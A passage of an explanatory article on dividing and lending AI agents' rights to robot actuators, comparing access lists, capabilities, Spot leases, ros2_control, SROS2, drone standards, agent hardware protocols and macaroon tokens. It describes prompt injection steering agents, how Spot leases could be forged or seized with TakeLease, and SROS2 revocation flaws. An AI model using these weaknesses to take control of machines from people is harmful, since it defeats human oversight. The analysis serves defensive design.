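# Capability-based access control for machines operated by AI: can rights to actuators be divided and transferred safely?

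## What it means for a program to hold a right to a machine

Capability-based access control is a method for deciding what a computer program may do. A program can use a thing only if it holds a capability, which is an unforgeable reference that names the thing and carries the right to use it in stated ways. A program with no capability for the printer cannot print, no matter who runs it. Computer scientists devised the method in the 1960s for shared computers, mostly to control access to files and regions of memory. Engineers can also apply it to actuators, such as motors, valves, heaters and locks, which turn commands into physical effects.

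The holder of a capability is a process, a running program that can have its own rights. An AI agent may consist of one or more processes. When a single control program runs the whole machine, there is little to divide, but once several agents share the machine, somebody has to decide which of them can move the arm.

That situation is close because general-purpose language models can now operate robots. Earlier in 2026, the AI company Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly. By early October, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) described an Astra model painting a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap physical arm. In November, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested models on a simulated humanoid. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that a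 later Astra model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, but that no model ended an episode with any laundry in the washing machine.

One example is a small laboratory cell with four actuators: a robot arm, a gripper at the end of the arm, a heating block that warms flasks, and an extractor fan that draws off fumes. Three AI agents, each a single process, work in the cell. The planning agent takes the day's job from a chemist and starts with rights to all four devices. It lends the arm and gripper to a transport agent, which carries flasks, and the heating block to a heating agent. It keeps control of the fan, but lets the heating agent read the fan's speed and do nothing else with it.

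### The table of rights

*Protection* (Lampson, 1971) introduced the access matrix, the usual way to picture such an arrangement. Each row stands for a subject, which in the laboratory is a process, and each column for an object that needs protecting. Each entry lists what the row's subject may do to the column's object.

| | Arm | Gripper | Heating block | Extractor fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning agent | move, lend | open, close, lend | set temperature, lend | set speed, read speed, lend |
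| Transport agent | move | open, close | | |
| Heating agent | | | set temperature | read speed |

Most entries in a real matrix are empty, so Lampson thought it impractical to store the matrix as a table. Designers can instead split it by column or by row. A column lists every process that may use one device, and this list, kept with the device, is an access control list. A row lists everything that one process may use, and each filled entry, kept with the process, is a capability. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, define a capability as "an unforgeable ticket". As with a ticket, the system only has to check that a capability is genuine, whereas to use an access control list it has to identify the process making the request.

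Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* traces the capability model to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In that design, every computation ran under a list of capabilities that the system maintained. A program referred to a capability by its position in the list, so it could not make one up. Capabilities covered input and output operations on peripheral devices as well as reading and writing segments of memory. A program could also create a subordinate program and grant it some of its own capabilities, possibly in weaker form, but it could not grant a right that its own list did not already imply. The 1966 design therefore included most of what the laboratory cell needs, though for devices such as teletypes and tape drives rather than heaters.

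*Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, argues that access control lists and capabilities differ in which way their references point. People often conclude that the two are the same thing stored differently, because rows and columns hold the same entries. An access control list is stored with the heating block and points at processes, so a process needs a separate name for the block, such as "heater-1", from a namespace that everyone shares. A capability is held by the process and points at the block, so it can also serve as the block's name.

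An access control list has to name its subjects, and somebody has to keep those names current. This is manageable for people, who join and leave a laboratory slowly, but Bucci, Caballero and colleagues point out in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* that AI agents may last only seconds. Miller and colleagues knew of no access-list system that treated individual processes as separate subjects. These systems usually list user accounts, and everything a user runs gets that user's rights. If the transport agent and the heating agent both run under the chemist's account, the heating block's list gives them the same rights.

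Lists are easier to audit, though. A safety officer who wants to know who can turn on the heater can read one column and find the names of people she can phone. With capabilities, she would have to check every process in the building or keep a separate record of each loan. But the two schemes also differ in what they can prevent, and Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that they are fundamentally different.

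### The confused deputy

An accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, shows the difference most clearly. Hardy describes it in *The Confused Deputy*. Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics on how customers used the language to a file in its own directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the compiler to write there because it had the right to do so, and the billing records were lost.

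It is hard to say which line of the compiler's code was at fault. The programmers could not have barred writes to the compiler's directory by name, because it had no name yet when they wrote that part, and some customers might have good reason to write there. Barring writes to the billing file alone would not have protected the other sensitive files, or those added later. Tymshare tried adding a system call that let a program choose between the customer's rights and its own, but some applications soon needed more than two sets of rights. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they included fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

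Hardy concluded that the compiler held rights from two sources and had no way to specify which to use. A program tricked into using its own rights for someone who lacks them is now known as a confused deputy. The trick depends on ambient authority, which means rights that apply to any request a program makes because of what the program is or whose account it runs under, without the program selecting them.

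Ambient authority is everywhere in ordinary computing. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that both copy a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the copying program two names, so the program must be able to open any file the user might have typed. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the command shell opens the two files first and hands them over already open. The second program needs no other access to the file system at all. (On a normal Unix machine it has that access anyway.)

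Hardy's remedy extends the second style to everything. The customer passes the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A customer with no right to the billing file cannot pass a capability for it. The compiler writes its statistics using a separate capability, which the staff gave it for that one file. Because each capability both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it, the compiler can no longer make the mistake it made at Tymshare, where it applied the staff's right to a file the customer had named.

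The same mistake can easily happen with machinery. Suppose the cell has a reset service that can restart any device a caller names. The heating agent misidentifies which device has frozen and sends the name of the gripper. The service has the right to restart the gripper and does so, the jaws open, and a flask falls. If the service had required a capability for the device, the heating agent could not have caused the restart, because it has no capability for the gripper.

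Capabilities do not prevent a process from using rights it properly holds badly. This gap is bigger for AI agents than it was for compilers, because outsiders can influence an agent's decisions by planting text in what it reads. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, describe an agent that is allowed to send a summary to Alice and reads a document telling it to copy Bob. A correct check stops the message if the grant covers only Alice, but if the grant covers both, the planted text can cause the agent to include Bob. Similarly, planted text can cause a heating agent that is allowed to go to 80 °C to do so at the wrong time.

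### One right, written out

The heating agent's capability for the heating block might look like this, next to the one it came from.

| | Planning agent's capability | Heating agent's capability |
|---|---|---|
| Device | heating block | heating block |
| Operations | set temperature, read temperature, switch off | set temperature, read temperature, switch off |
| Limits | at most 200 °C | at most 80 °C, rising by at most 5 °C a minute |
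| Expiry | 18:00 | 14:30, or after 60 seconds without renewal |
| Onward lending | allowed, in narrower form | not allowed |

Delegation is passing a right, or part of it, from one process to another. Attenuation is narrowing the right before passing it on. Here the planning agent kept the device and operations the same and narrowed the other three fields. It lowered the temperature limit and added a maximum heating rate, set an earlier expiry, and barred the heating agent from delegating the right further. Wei and Xiong's general rule is that a delegated grant may drop permitted effects and add conditions, but may not add effects or drop conditions. Their grants also record who issued them and for which task, and can include a budget, a count of uses and a maximum length for the chain of delegations. The sixty-second clause in the table makes the heating agent's right a lease, which lapses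 unless someone renews it or the holder uses it in time.

Bucci and colleagues count a loan of a right as delegation only if the lender can withdraw it separately and every use can be traced to the borrower. Sharing a password, which they call impersonation, meets neither condition. If the planning agent shared its login with the heating agent, nobody could cut off the heating agent without also cutting off the planning agent, and the log would show one name for both.

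The last row of the table is the most doubtful. Lampson's matrix had a "copy flag" that decided whether a subject could pass a right on, because without it a half-tested subordinate program could give access away at will. Bucci and colleagues think that banning such transfers makes systems less secure, because a borrower that needs help will either share its secret or issue commands on the helper's behalf. Either way, the record of who did what is lost. The objection about secrets has less force where the system keeps the capability in a protected list, since the borrower then has no secret to share. The objection about relaying commands still holds, because no flag on the heating agent's capability can stop the agent from doing what another program asks.

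Revocation means withdrawing a right granted earlier. In 1971 Lampson called it an unresolved issue whether an object's owner should be able to take access away at all, and for decades afterwards researchers wrote that capabilities could not be revoked. Miller and colleagues show how to do it with a forwarder, a small program that passes each command along. The planning agent gives the transport agent a reference to the forwarder instead of its own reference to the arm, and keeps the control that stops the forwarder. Once the planning agent uses that control, the transport agent still has its capability, but commands sent through it no longer reach the arm, whether they come from the transport agent or from any process to which it lent the capability.

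The gateway is the trusted component that checks each command against a capability before the actuator receives it. If the heating agent asks for 95 °C, the gateway confirms that the capability is genuine, has not expired and has not been withdrawn. It then finds "set temperature" among the permitted operations, compares 95 °C with the limit of 80 °C, and refuses to pass the command to the heater. Bucci and colleagues add that the device's owner must trust this component, and that checks made anywhere else only save time. The gateway must also be the only way to reach the actuator. If a service port on the back of the heating block accepts commands from the laboratory network, those commands bypass the gateway and the five fields above do not restrict them.

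### Permission and authority

So far, a right has meant what a process can do directly. Miller and Shapiro call this permission and distinguish it from authority, which is everything a process can cause, including through other processes that act for it.

The transport agent has no permission to use the heating block, so its entry for the block in the table is blank. Suppose the heating agent's designers have told it to be helpful, and it raises the temperature whenever the transport agent reports that a flask is in place and asks for heat. The transport agent can then warm the block to 80 °C by sending a message. The gateway accepts the resulting commands because each one carries the heating agent's valid capability. The transport agent therefore has authority over the heater, even though the table has not changed.

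The table shows what each program has permission to do. Working out a program's authority also requires knowing how the programs behave, which is difficult when one of them is a language model whose behaviour nobody has written down. Miller and Shapiro suggest cautiously assuming that any process may do anything it has permission to do, then following the references to see what could affect what. This can reliably show that one process cannot affect another, but otherwise it shows only that it might. In the cell, if the transport agent has no reference to the heating agent or to anything that leads there, it cannot send the message, which rules out that route. If the two can communicate, the transport agent can get no more by asking than the heating agent itself has, which is a good reason to have set the limit at 80 °C and not at 200 °C.

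### Where a machine differs from a file

This reasoning has a limit, which Miller and Shapiro acknowledge. Devices sit on the boundary of their model, joined to the outside world "by unexplained means". That is a fair simplification for a theory of programs, but in a laboratory, people get hurt in the part left unexplained. The transport agent can heat a flask without sending the heating agent a message, by setting the flask down on a block that is already hot. The workbench connects the two agents even if they have no reference in common.

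Wei and Xiong remark that once a system has actuators, a wrong permit "moves a motor rather than a row". The damage is also harder to undo. Lost billing records, such as Tymshare's, can be restored if there is a copy, but a protein sample that has spent ten minutes at 80 °C cannot. Checking a log or running an audit afterwards is therefore less useful for machines than for office systems. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) lists wear, errors of sensing and movement, and consequences "that cannot always be reset" among the problems that physical systems add to those of AI agents. Zhu and Cai wrote in the month when Anthropic previewed its Model Hardware Standard, a common driver layer through which agents could find and operate many kinds of device.

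Two agents with valid rights to the same machine can also issue conflicting commands. Any number of processes can read a file at once without harm, and programmers have long had locks for when several need to write to it. The planning agent in the example has lent the arm to the transport agent and kept its own right to move it, and the table of rights has no entry that forbids them from moving it at the same time. If the planning agent sends the arm left while the transport agent is sending it down, both commands are within their limits, but the arm may follow a path that neither agent planned, possibly through the glassware.

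When an administrator withdraws a program's right to a file, the file stays as it was, but withdrawing a right to a machine has physical consequences. If the transport agent loses its right to the gripper while the gripper is holding a flask of hot acid at shoulder height, the gripper can either keep holding the flask, with no agent in charge of it, or drop it. Cutting power to the arm may lock the joints or let them sag, depending on the brakes, and the heating block will stay hot for a while regardless. Someone has to choose in advance what the machine will do, so withdrawing the right amounts to giving the machine another command.

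Whether the planning agent can safely lend out its four devices therefore depends on three questions. The first is whether a right can leak to the wrong program, as when the transport agent obtains the heating agent's capability. The second is whether a program that holds only the right it was meant to hold can still cause effects beyond the grant, either through another agent that helps it or through a physical interaction, such as between a hot block and a badly placed flask. The third is whether the machine ends up in a safe state when someone withdraws the right, with the acid on the bench and the fan still running.

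## How existing robots and laboratory interfaces divide control

Several programs can share control of Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. Customers can add an arm and a gripper and write their own software for the robot. A person's tablet, a navigation service and an inspection program may all be ready to send commands at once, so Spot uses leases to decide which commands to follow. Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service* explains that a program needs a lease to move anything, but can read the cameras and the robot's state without one.

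### Spot's leases

Each lease on Spot covers a resource. The "body" resource is the whole robot and divides into the arm, the gripper and "mobility" (the legs), so a program with the body lease controls all three. Each resource can have only one owner at a time. If the laboratory cell's planning agent and transport agent both sent commands to Spot's arm, the robot would reject one agent's commands.

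A program gets a lease by calling AcquireLease, which works only if the resource has no active owner. It attaches the lease to every command and keeps sending "keep-alive" signals to show that it is still running and in contact. Boston Dynamics' *Lease* documents a software library that sends these signals every two seconds by default. When the program has finished, it returns the lease.

If the signals stop for long enough, the lease becomes stale and another program can acquire it. In the file that defines the format of lease messages, Boston Dynamics (2022) specifies that the robot still accepts commands the old owner sends with a stale lease, and that using the lease makes it fresh again. But a comment further down the same file describes the service revoking the lease instead, and according to the library's documentation, the robot will typically also stop and power off. The heating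 agent's lease in the laboratory cell was stricter, because it ended whether or not anyone else wanted the heating block.

A lease contains the name of the resource, the names of the programs that have held the lease, a sequence of whole numbers, and an "epoch", a label for the period in which the sequence is valid. The lease service on the robot sets the first number in the sequence, called the root number, and uses a higher one for each new lease. A program lends its lease by adding a number to the end of the sequence to make a sub-lease, so the holder of [3] can give another program [3, 1].

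To decide between two leases for the same resource, the robot compares their sequences from the left, and the first position where they differ settles the matter. The higher number there wins:

- [6, 1] beats [5, 13], because 6 is higher than 5. The 13 never comes into it, so the latest program to acquire the robot wins however many sub-leases the previous owner made.
- [1, 2, 11] beats [1, 2, 10]. The first two numbers are the same, so the third decides. (The documentation attributes this to the "second sequence number", which looks like a slip.)

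The robot compares sequences only within one epoch. The service can pick a random epoch at startup, which makes any lease from before a restart useless.

Boston Dynamics gives an example of a whole chain of leases, shown here with numbers added. Suppose a tablet owns the robot with root number 5. An inspection program takes over and gets [6]. It lends [6, 1] to the navigation service, which lends [6, 1, 1] to the service that carries out movement commands. If the tablet now tries to make the robot walk, the robot rejects the command because the tablet's lease still begins with 5.

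The same numbers keep commands in order. The client library increases the last number before each command, so if a command arrives late, its number is lower than one the robot has already received, and the robot rejects it. Boston Dynamics compares this to a Lamport logical clock, a counter that orders events without using clock time.

The comparison also gives a lender a simple way to take control back. If the inspection program sends its next command with [6, 2], that lease outranks [6, 1] and every sub-lease made from it, including [6, 1, 1] or [6, 1, 500]. The lender only has to issue a newer command that reaches the service in question, so it doesn't need a forwarder like the one Miller and colleagues described.

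A program can narrow a Spot lease only by limiting which devices it covers, for example by splitting off a lease for the arm alone. A lease has no field for a speed or force limit, an expiry time or a ban on further lending. Spot's leases therefore could not reproduce any of the restrictions that the planning agent placed on the heating agent, since none of them limited the choice of device.

### What stops a program from forging a lease

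A capability has to be unforgeable, but Boston Dynamics' lease format itself has no signature or secret. Its *lease_validator.py* (2023), the code for services that sit between an application and the robot, compares the resource, epoch and sequence but does not check who wrote them.

The robot also checks that the lease service issued the root number, so a program cannot gain priority by making up a root such as [900]. It could, however, copy the current root and change the rest. If the owner's latest command carried [6, 12], a lease of [6, 13] in the same epoch would count as newer, and a lease of [6, 1000000] would block the owner's next commands as well. A program can easily find these numbers, because the robot includes the latest lease it has recorded when it refuses a command, and a program can also request the full details of every lease in use.

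Forging a lease is even easier for a borrower. The navigation service, which holds [6, 1], can write [6, 2] and outrank its lender, and the client library includes a function that creates a newer lease from any existing one. A borrower with a lease for the arm could also change the word "arm" in it to "body". Boston Dynamics may make checks that it has not described, but the ones it has described would not prevent any of this.

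Boston Dynamics says that lease ownership makes operation safer by preventing "accidental commands from disturbing the current owner's application". It doesn't present leases as a defence against attackers. An AI agent may interfere deliberately, either because it has read planted instructions or in order to finish its task.

The login system keeps out unauthorized users. A security white paper from Boston Dynamics (2024) describes encrypted connections, password-protected accounts, and a login token that the robot signs with its own key. Boston Dynamics' *Base Services* adds that nearly every service requires the token, which lasts twelve hours and works only on the robot that issued it. A computer mounted on the robot can also register for a token, but a logged-in user has to approve it first.

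The robot has two kinds of account, one for administrators, who can configure it, and one for ordinary users, who can operate it. No account covers only the gripper. (Orbit, the company's fleet management software, has since gained customisable access levels for its users, according to The Robot Report.) The signed token therefore can't be divided, while the lease can be divided but isn't signed. A capability for the arm alone would need to be a single object that is both signed and divisible.

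A logged-in program hardly needs to forge anything, because it can call TakeLease, which takes the resource from its current owner by force and returns a new lease with a higher root number. According to the 2022 message file, future policies may block some takeovers, but most should succeed. Boston Dynamics reserves the call for a human "who is aware of what they're taking control from". However, the call doesn't check that a human is making it, and other people's software has not followed the rule. DroneDeploy's "acquire" function takes the lease by force if another program owns it. In UW Robot Learning's 2021 tutorial, *Sending Commands to Boston Dynamics Spot*, the beginner's script also gets its lease by force. An AI agent that writes code from examples like these could accidentally take control from a person.

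Removing TakeLease would be worse than keeping it, because a person with a tablet uses it to take the robot back from a program that has gone wrong. But the program can also use it to take control from the person. A fix would have to rank the two, and leases as documented rank holders only by who took the lease most recently.

### Claims on single joints

Many robots run on ROS 2, an open-source collection of robot software in which programs called nodes exchange messages over named channels called topics. One of its frameworks, ros2_control, divides control of a machine more finely than Spot does. The software for each piece of hardware offers "command interfaces", such as the target position of one joint or its target velocity. A controller, a routine that calculates motor commands many times a second, must claim the interfaces it needs before it starts.

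Once a controller claims an interface, no other controller can use it until the first one releases it, as ICube Robotics explains. All controllers can still read, according to *ros2_control for everyone*. One joint can have several interfaces, so claims alone would let one controller set a joint's position while another set its velocity. ICube Robotics's conclusion that two controllers can never command the same hardware at the same time is therefore slightly too strong. The hardware's own software has to reject such conflicting claims, and ROS-Industrial's *Robots with Multiple Interfaces* includes two deliberately illegal controllers to demonstrate this.

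A ros2_control claim is closer to a capability than a Spot lease is. The controller receives a "loaned" interface, an object in memory through which it writes its commands, so it can move the joint if and only if it has the object. The ros2_control source code records only whether each interface is claimed, since it doesn't need the claimant's name.

But controllers are plug-ins that the controller manager loads into its own program, where they share memory, so a faulty or hostile controller could write to an interface it never claimed. In the terms used for the laboratory cell, all the controllers together are one process, and the claims prevent collisions between well-behaved routines.

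To transfer control, an operator asks the controller manager to deactivate one controller and activate another, which takes over the claims. ros2_control's *Controller Manager* documents this switching service but mentions no restriction on who may call it. There is no mechanism for lending a claim, but controllers can be chained so that one supplies the input of the next. The first can then move a joint it has no claim on, which illustrates Miller and Shapiro's distinction between permission and authority.

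An AI agent would usually not hold a claim itself. It would send a target to a controller over a topic, and the controller would use its own claim to move the joint. If the planning agent and the transport agent both send targets to the same arm controller, the claims don't prevent a conflict, because only the controller holds one. The controller is much like Hardy's compiler, since it uses its own authority to carry out other programs' requests. Somebody therefore has to decide which programs may send targets on that topic.

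### Permissions tied to a name

ROS 2 controls access through SROS2, a set of security tools that gives a program a cryptographic identity and a signed permissions file. ROS 2's *Setting access controls* works through the file for a demonstration program called "talker". The file lists the talker's name, the dates between which the file is valid, and the topics on which the talker may send and receive, and it denies everything else. The dates run from 2021 to 2031, which is too long for a temporary lease. With strict enforcement on, the talker will not start if someone redirects it to a topic outside the list.

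The tutorial describes the result as "explicit access control lists". The term fits because ROS 2 binds each permissions file to the authenticated name of its subject, so no other program can use the file. However, the file stays with the program, as a row of Lampson's matrix would, rather than with the topic.

The talker therefore cannot lend part of its rights to a helper. Somebody with the permissions authority's private key has to sign another file, which tools can generate from a policy for the whole system in the format that *ROS 2 Access Control Policies* (White and Fazzari, 2019) specifies. This makes it hard for a right to leak, but it would be too slow for Bucci and colleagues' agents, which last only seconds.

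SROS2 divides control by topic. Its permissions file could let the heating agent send only on the heater's topic, but the file lists topics and not values, so the agent could request 95 °C as easily as 80 °C. The rights aren't exclusive, since any number of files can name the same topic. They also can't be divided more finely than the identities that hold them, and ROS 2 lets designers assign one identity to each process, user account or robot, or to a whole swarm.

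The signatures make these permissions much harder to forge than a Spot lease, but ROS 2 leaves security off by default. Even when it is on, a program with a faulty configuration starts without protection unless the administrator has also chosen the "Enforce" setting.

Withdrawing access has also been a problem. According to the survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), Deng and colleagues found three design flaws in SROS2 in 2022, one of which let a compromised program keep its access after an administrator revoked its certificate. The survey also describes a 2025 demonstration in which a doctored copy of the SROS2 command-line tool leaked secret credentials while setting up a new identity. An attacker with those credentials can pose as a legitimate program and produce valid signatures.

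### The camera and the aircraft

NATO's standard for drone control stations, STANAG 4586, divides control of a drone by function. According to Defense Update's *STANAG 4586*, NATO ratified it in 2002 so that member nations could use each other's drones. FAS's *Interoperability Levels* reproduces the standard's five levels from a briefing slide. At level 1 a station receives the drone's data second-hand, and at level 2 it receives the data directly. Level 3 adds control of the payload, such as a camera. Level 4 adds control of the aircraft in flight, and level 5 adds launch and recovery.

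A patrol with level 3 can point the camera while somebody else flies the drone. According to the scope of the 2012 edition, quoted in EverySpec's *STANAG 4586*, levels 3 to 5 assume that people outside the unit responsible for the drone will operate it, its payload or both.

The step from level 4 to level 5 is the most interesting one for anyone drawing up a table of rights, because a table with one column per actuator cannot represent it. A drone uses much the same engine and control surfaces to land as to cruise, so a right to fly but not to land must depend on what the aircraft is doing at the time. In the laboratory cell, the equivalent would be a right to move the arm except while it is holding acid.

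In NATO's design, each drone has a "vehicle specific module" in the place where a gateway would go. The module translates standard commands into ones specific to the drone's autopilot and payload, as Kutta Technologies' *STANAG 4586 Interoperability* explains. It would be a natural place to check rights as well. The levels alone do not determine which station prevails when two both have level 4. Soldiers can settle that by rank and over the radio, but AI agents would need a written rule.

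### Two interfaces for AI agents

Two interfaces designed for AI agents appeared in 2026. Anthropic released one of them, the Model Hardware Standard, as a research preview on 27 August, according to *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with new way for scientists* (Forlini, 2026). It gives every laboratory device a driver with the same two kinds of command. "Read" gets a value, such as a temperature, and "write" sets one.

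It is sensible to grant read and write access separately. The heating agent, for example, could read from the extractor fan but not write to it. But Anthropic presents reading and writing as ways of making devices easy to connect, and its announcement does not mention giving an agent only one of them.

The driver also produces a reference file for each device, listing what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits "will be enforced". Users supply this information in ordinary language, either in written notes or in an interview with an AI agent. If the limits come from the same source, as the description suggests, they depend on someone remembering to mention, for example, that the heating block cracks above 200 °C.

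Strands Agents' *Robots working together*, from a participant in the preview, adds that devices declare their bounds, emergency stops and interlocks, which block an action until some condition holds. It says that agents operate within these "by default", but doesn't explain who can change the default.

These limits belong to the device, so they apply equally to every agent and can't be stricter for one that is less trusted. The heating block in the cell might declare a limit of 200 °C, which would bind both the planning agent and the heating agent. Enforcing the heating agent's own limit of 80 °C would require a further layer that identifies the agent making each request. Device limits are still useful because they hold even when the wrong program has obtained a right.

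The standard also lets agents write scripts that chain driver commands together, because an agent is too slow to reason about every adjustment of a laser. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude, the company's AI model, repeatedly nudged a laser and watched the beam through a camera until it understood the effect. It then wrote a script that aligns the laser with a single command. At the quantum computing company QuEra, an agent developed a controller that recovers a laser's precise frequency without human help 99.3% of the time.

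For access control, such a script is a new process that does the agent's work and may still be running after the agent has moved on. Anthropic's announcement does not specify whether the script uses the agent's rights or has its own, or whether it stops if the chemist withdraws the agent's right to the laser. It also does not specify whether one agent can lend a device to another, or whether two agents can write to the same device at once and, if so, which one takes priority. Preview participants may already have answers, but Anthropic plans to make the standard open source only later.

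A fixed script has one advantage over the agent that wrote it, in that a person can read the script before it runs and work out what it could do to the machine.

The problem of the helpful heating agent recurs when several devices share a network. Strands Robots, the library through which Amazon Web Services will support the standard, can link robots in a "mesh". The mesh is off by default. Once it is on, a single tool lets an agent send plain-language instructions to another robot, address all of them, or trigger an emergency stop for the fleet. In an example from the Strands post, one agent asks a mobile robot to fetch a bin of parts. The post does not describe any check on which agents may ask which robots for what. Without such a check, an agent could have considerable authority over the mobile robot even if it had no driver for it.

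*HACP* (Sun, 2026) proposes the second interface, the Hardware Agent Capability Protocol, which lets agents operate small computers and the devices wired to them. It is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force and which carries no endorsement from it. The draft dates from May 2026 and had a stated expiry of 2 November. The protocol has a reference implementation.

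In HACP, a trusted server owns the hardware. The operator registers a list of tools when the server starts, such as "gpio.set", which switches one of the computer's electrical pins on or off, and agents cannot add to the list. An agent opens a session and submits a task, which consists of an intent and a series of steps that each use one tool. The server checks the tool names and arguments of all the steps before running any. It logs each step so that a safety officer can see afterwards what each session did.

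Every tool has a risk level:

| Level | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | safe | reads only, no side effects |
| 1 | low | local change, easy to reverse |
| 2 | medium | physical actuation, or an effect on another process |
| 3 | high | irreversible, destructive or safety-critical |

Each session has a cap, and the server refuses any tool above it. The default cap is 2, which lets a session move things, so an operator who wants agents only to observe has to lower it.

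The levels are also coarse because they are assigned to tools, not to the hardware connected to them. In Sun's example, "gpio.set" has level 2 and turns on a status light. The same tool at the same level could switch a heater if one were wired to the pin. The operator could register a separate tool for the heater, with its own level and a restriction on its arguments, but safety would then depend on how carefully the operator splits up the tools.

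Sun uses "capability" for a tool on the list, and also for flags such as "CAP_GPIO_RW" that the server returns when a session opens. Neither is a capability in Dennis and Van Horn's sense. The flag describes what the agent's session may do, but it isn't a reference that the agent can narrow and give to another program. HACP's six core methods open and close a session, list the tools, and submit, check and cancel a task, but none transfers a right. The planning agent therefore could not lend the heating agent a session, even one capped at 80 °C. The heating agent would have to open its own, under whatever policy the operator had set.

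The planning agent could pass on its session identifier, but that would be what Bucci and colleagues call impersonation. On a single computer, the agents may be hard to tell apart anyway, because the default connection admits any user account in a certain group.

The server can report that hardware is busy, but no session owns a device between tasks or can take one from another session. Cancellation is cooperative, so an agent must wait for the current step to yield. The design has no lending, so it avoids the failures that chains of lending can cause. That may be a reasonable tradeoff for one agent and one small board.

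### The designs side by side

| Design | Unit of division | Exclusivity | Onward lending | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot leases | whole robot, arm, gripper or legs | one owner per resource | yes, by sub-lease | by force, normally succeeds |
| ros2_control | one command interface, such as a joint's position | one controller per interface | no, but controllers can form chains | by switching controllers |
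| SROS2 | topic | none | no, the authority must sign a new file | none |
| STANAG 4586 | payload, flight, launch and recovery | not settled by the levels | yes, to stations outside the drone's own unit | not settled by the levels |
| Model Hardware Standard | device, with read and write commands | not stated publicly | not stated publicly | not stated publicly |
| HACP | tool and risk level, for each session | "busy" error only | no | none |

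Nearly all the evidence in this section comes from manuals, standards and announcements. These describe what designers intended and how they built the systems, but they don't show whether the machines are safe in use. SROS2 is the exception, because researchers have attacked it and found flaws.

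## Digital tokens that lend a limited right to an AI agent

A cryptographic token is a short block of data that a program sends with each command. It lists what the program may do and ends in a code that other programs cannot forge. Such a token can be both divisible, like a Spot lease, and signed, like an SROS2 permissions file.

### Limits that a borrower cannot remove

One such token is the macaroon, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced in *Macaroons* (2014) for cloud services. It relies on a keyed hash, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code. Only someone with the key can recompute the code or produce the right one for a new message, and the code does not reveal the key.

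Suppose the gateway for the heating block has a secret key K. It makes a macaroon for the planning agent, which adds two limits and passes the result to the heating agent. H is the keyed hash, and its first argument is the key.

| Line | Added by | Signature after this line |
|---|---|---|
| identifier: block-7f3 | gateway | s₀ = H(K, "block-7f3") |
| temperature ≤ 200 °C | gateway | s₁ = H(s₀, "temperature ≤ 200 °C") |
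| temperature ≤ 80 °C | planning agent | s₂ = H(s₁, "temperature ≤ 80 °C") |
| time before 14:30 | planning agent | s₃ = H(s₂, "time before 14:30") |

A macaroon contains all of its lines but only the latest signature. Each signature is the key for the next one, so the planning agent, which has s₁, can add limits without contacting the gateway. The heating agent receives the four lines and s₃.

The heating agent would need s₂ to delete the 14:30 limit and s₁ to change 80 °C to 95 °C. It has neither, and it cannot compute either from s₃, because that would mean recovering a key from a keyed hash. It could add a line allowing temperatures up to 150 °C, but the 80 °C limit would still apply, because the gateway requires every line to hold.

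When a command arrives, the gateway uses the identifier to find K, recomputes the chain and compares the last result with the signature in the token. It then checks the command against each line. *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) formally defines security for such a scheme, and Birgisson and colleagues report that López-Alt proved three versions of the scheme secure.

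A limit can also depend on somebody else's confirmation, which is useful for machinery. The planning agent might require a monitoring program to confirm that the extractor fan is running. It picks a new key and encrypts it twice, once for the monitor (together with the condition) and once for the gateway. The heating agent sends the monitor its part. If the fan is running, the monitor uses the key to make a second macaroon, perhaps valid for five seconds, and the heating agent presents both. The gateway decrypts its own copy of the key to check the monitor's answer, so the gateway and the monitor need no prior arrangement. (If the fan stops after two seconds, the confirmation is still good for three more.)

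### Checking without a shared secret

Only a gateway that has K can check a macaroon, and any gateway that has K can also make one with any limits. This is fine for a single heating block, but if ten laboratories needed to check the same token, all ten would have to share K, and any of them could forge tokens that the others would accept.

With public-key signatures, a machine can check a token without holding a key that could issue one. Biscuit, an open-source token that works this way, is a chain of signed blocks. The Eclipse Foundation lists its version 6.0.0 for June 2025. The issuer signs the first block together with a new public key and gives the holder the matching private key. To add a limit, the holder uses that private key to sign another block together with another new public key, then passes on the token with only the newest private key. The borrower therefore can't replace an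 earlier block. Checking the whole chain requires only the issuer's public key.

In Biscuit's own example, a token with four file permissions takes 249 bytes, and it grows to 385 bytes when the holder restricts it to reading one file. Limits can be logical rules as well as simple comparisons. A rule in one block can use facts only from that block and earlier ones, so the original policy won't accept a new right that a borrower adds in a later block.

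The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations* (2026) examines which designs work without a network. With signed capabilities of this general type, a borrower can lend its right to others while offline, and a gateway that has the necessary keys can check the new capability on its own. But in every design compared, someone must reach a server or the resource itself to withdraw a right or to learn that it has been withdrawn.

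Another weakness is theft, because macaroons are bearer tokens, which anyone with a copy can use. The Decentralized Identity Foundation calls bearer tokens dangerous for agents because they tend to end up in logs and in the text that agents process. It recommends tokens that work only with a separate key, held by a simpler program outside the agent. The heating agent could then ask that program to sign its command but could not reveal the key, even if someone persuaded it to try.

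### Tokens for single tool calls

Several research groups have adapted these ideas to AI agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) mentions CAPMAS, which chooses the initial rights by matching them to the meaning of the task and then narrows them with macaroons. The hashes in the macaroons prevent a borrower from widening the rights later, but they don't correct a bad initial choice.

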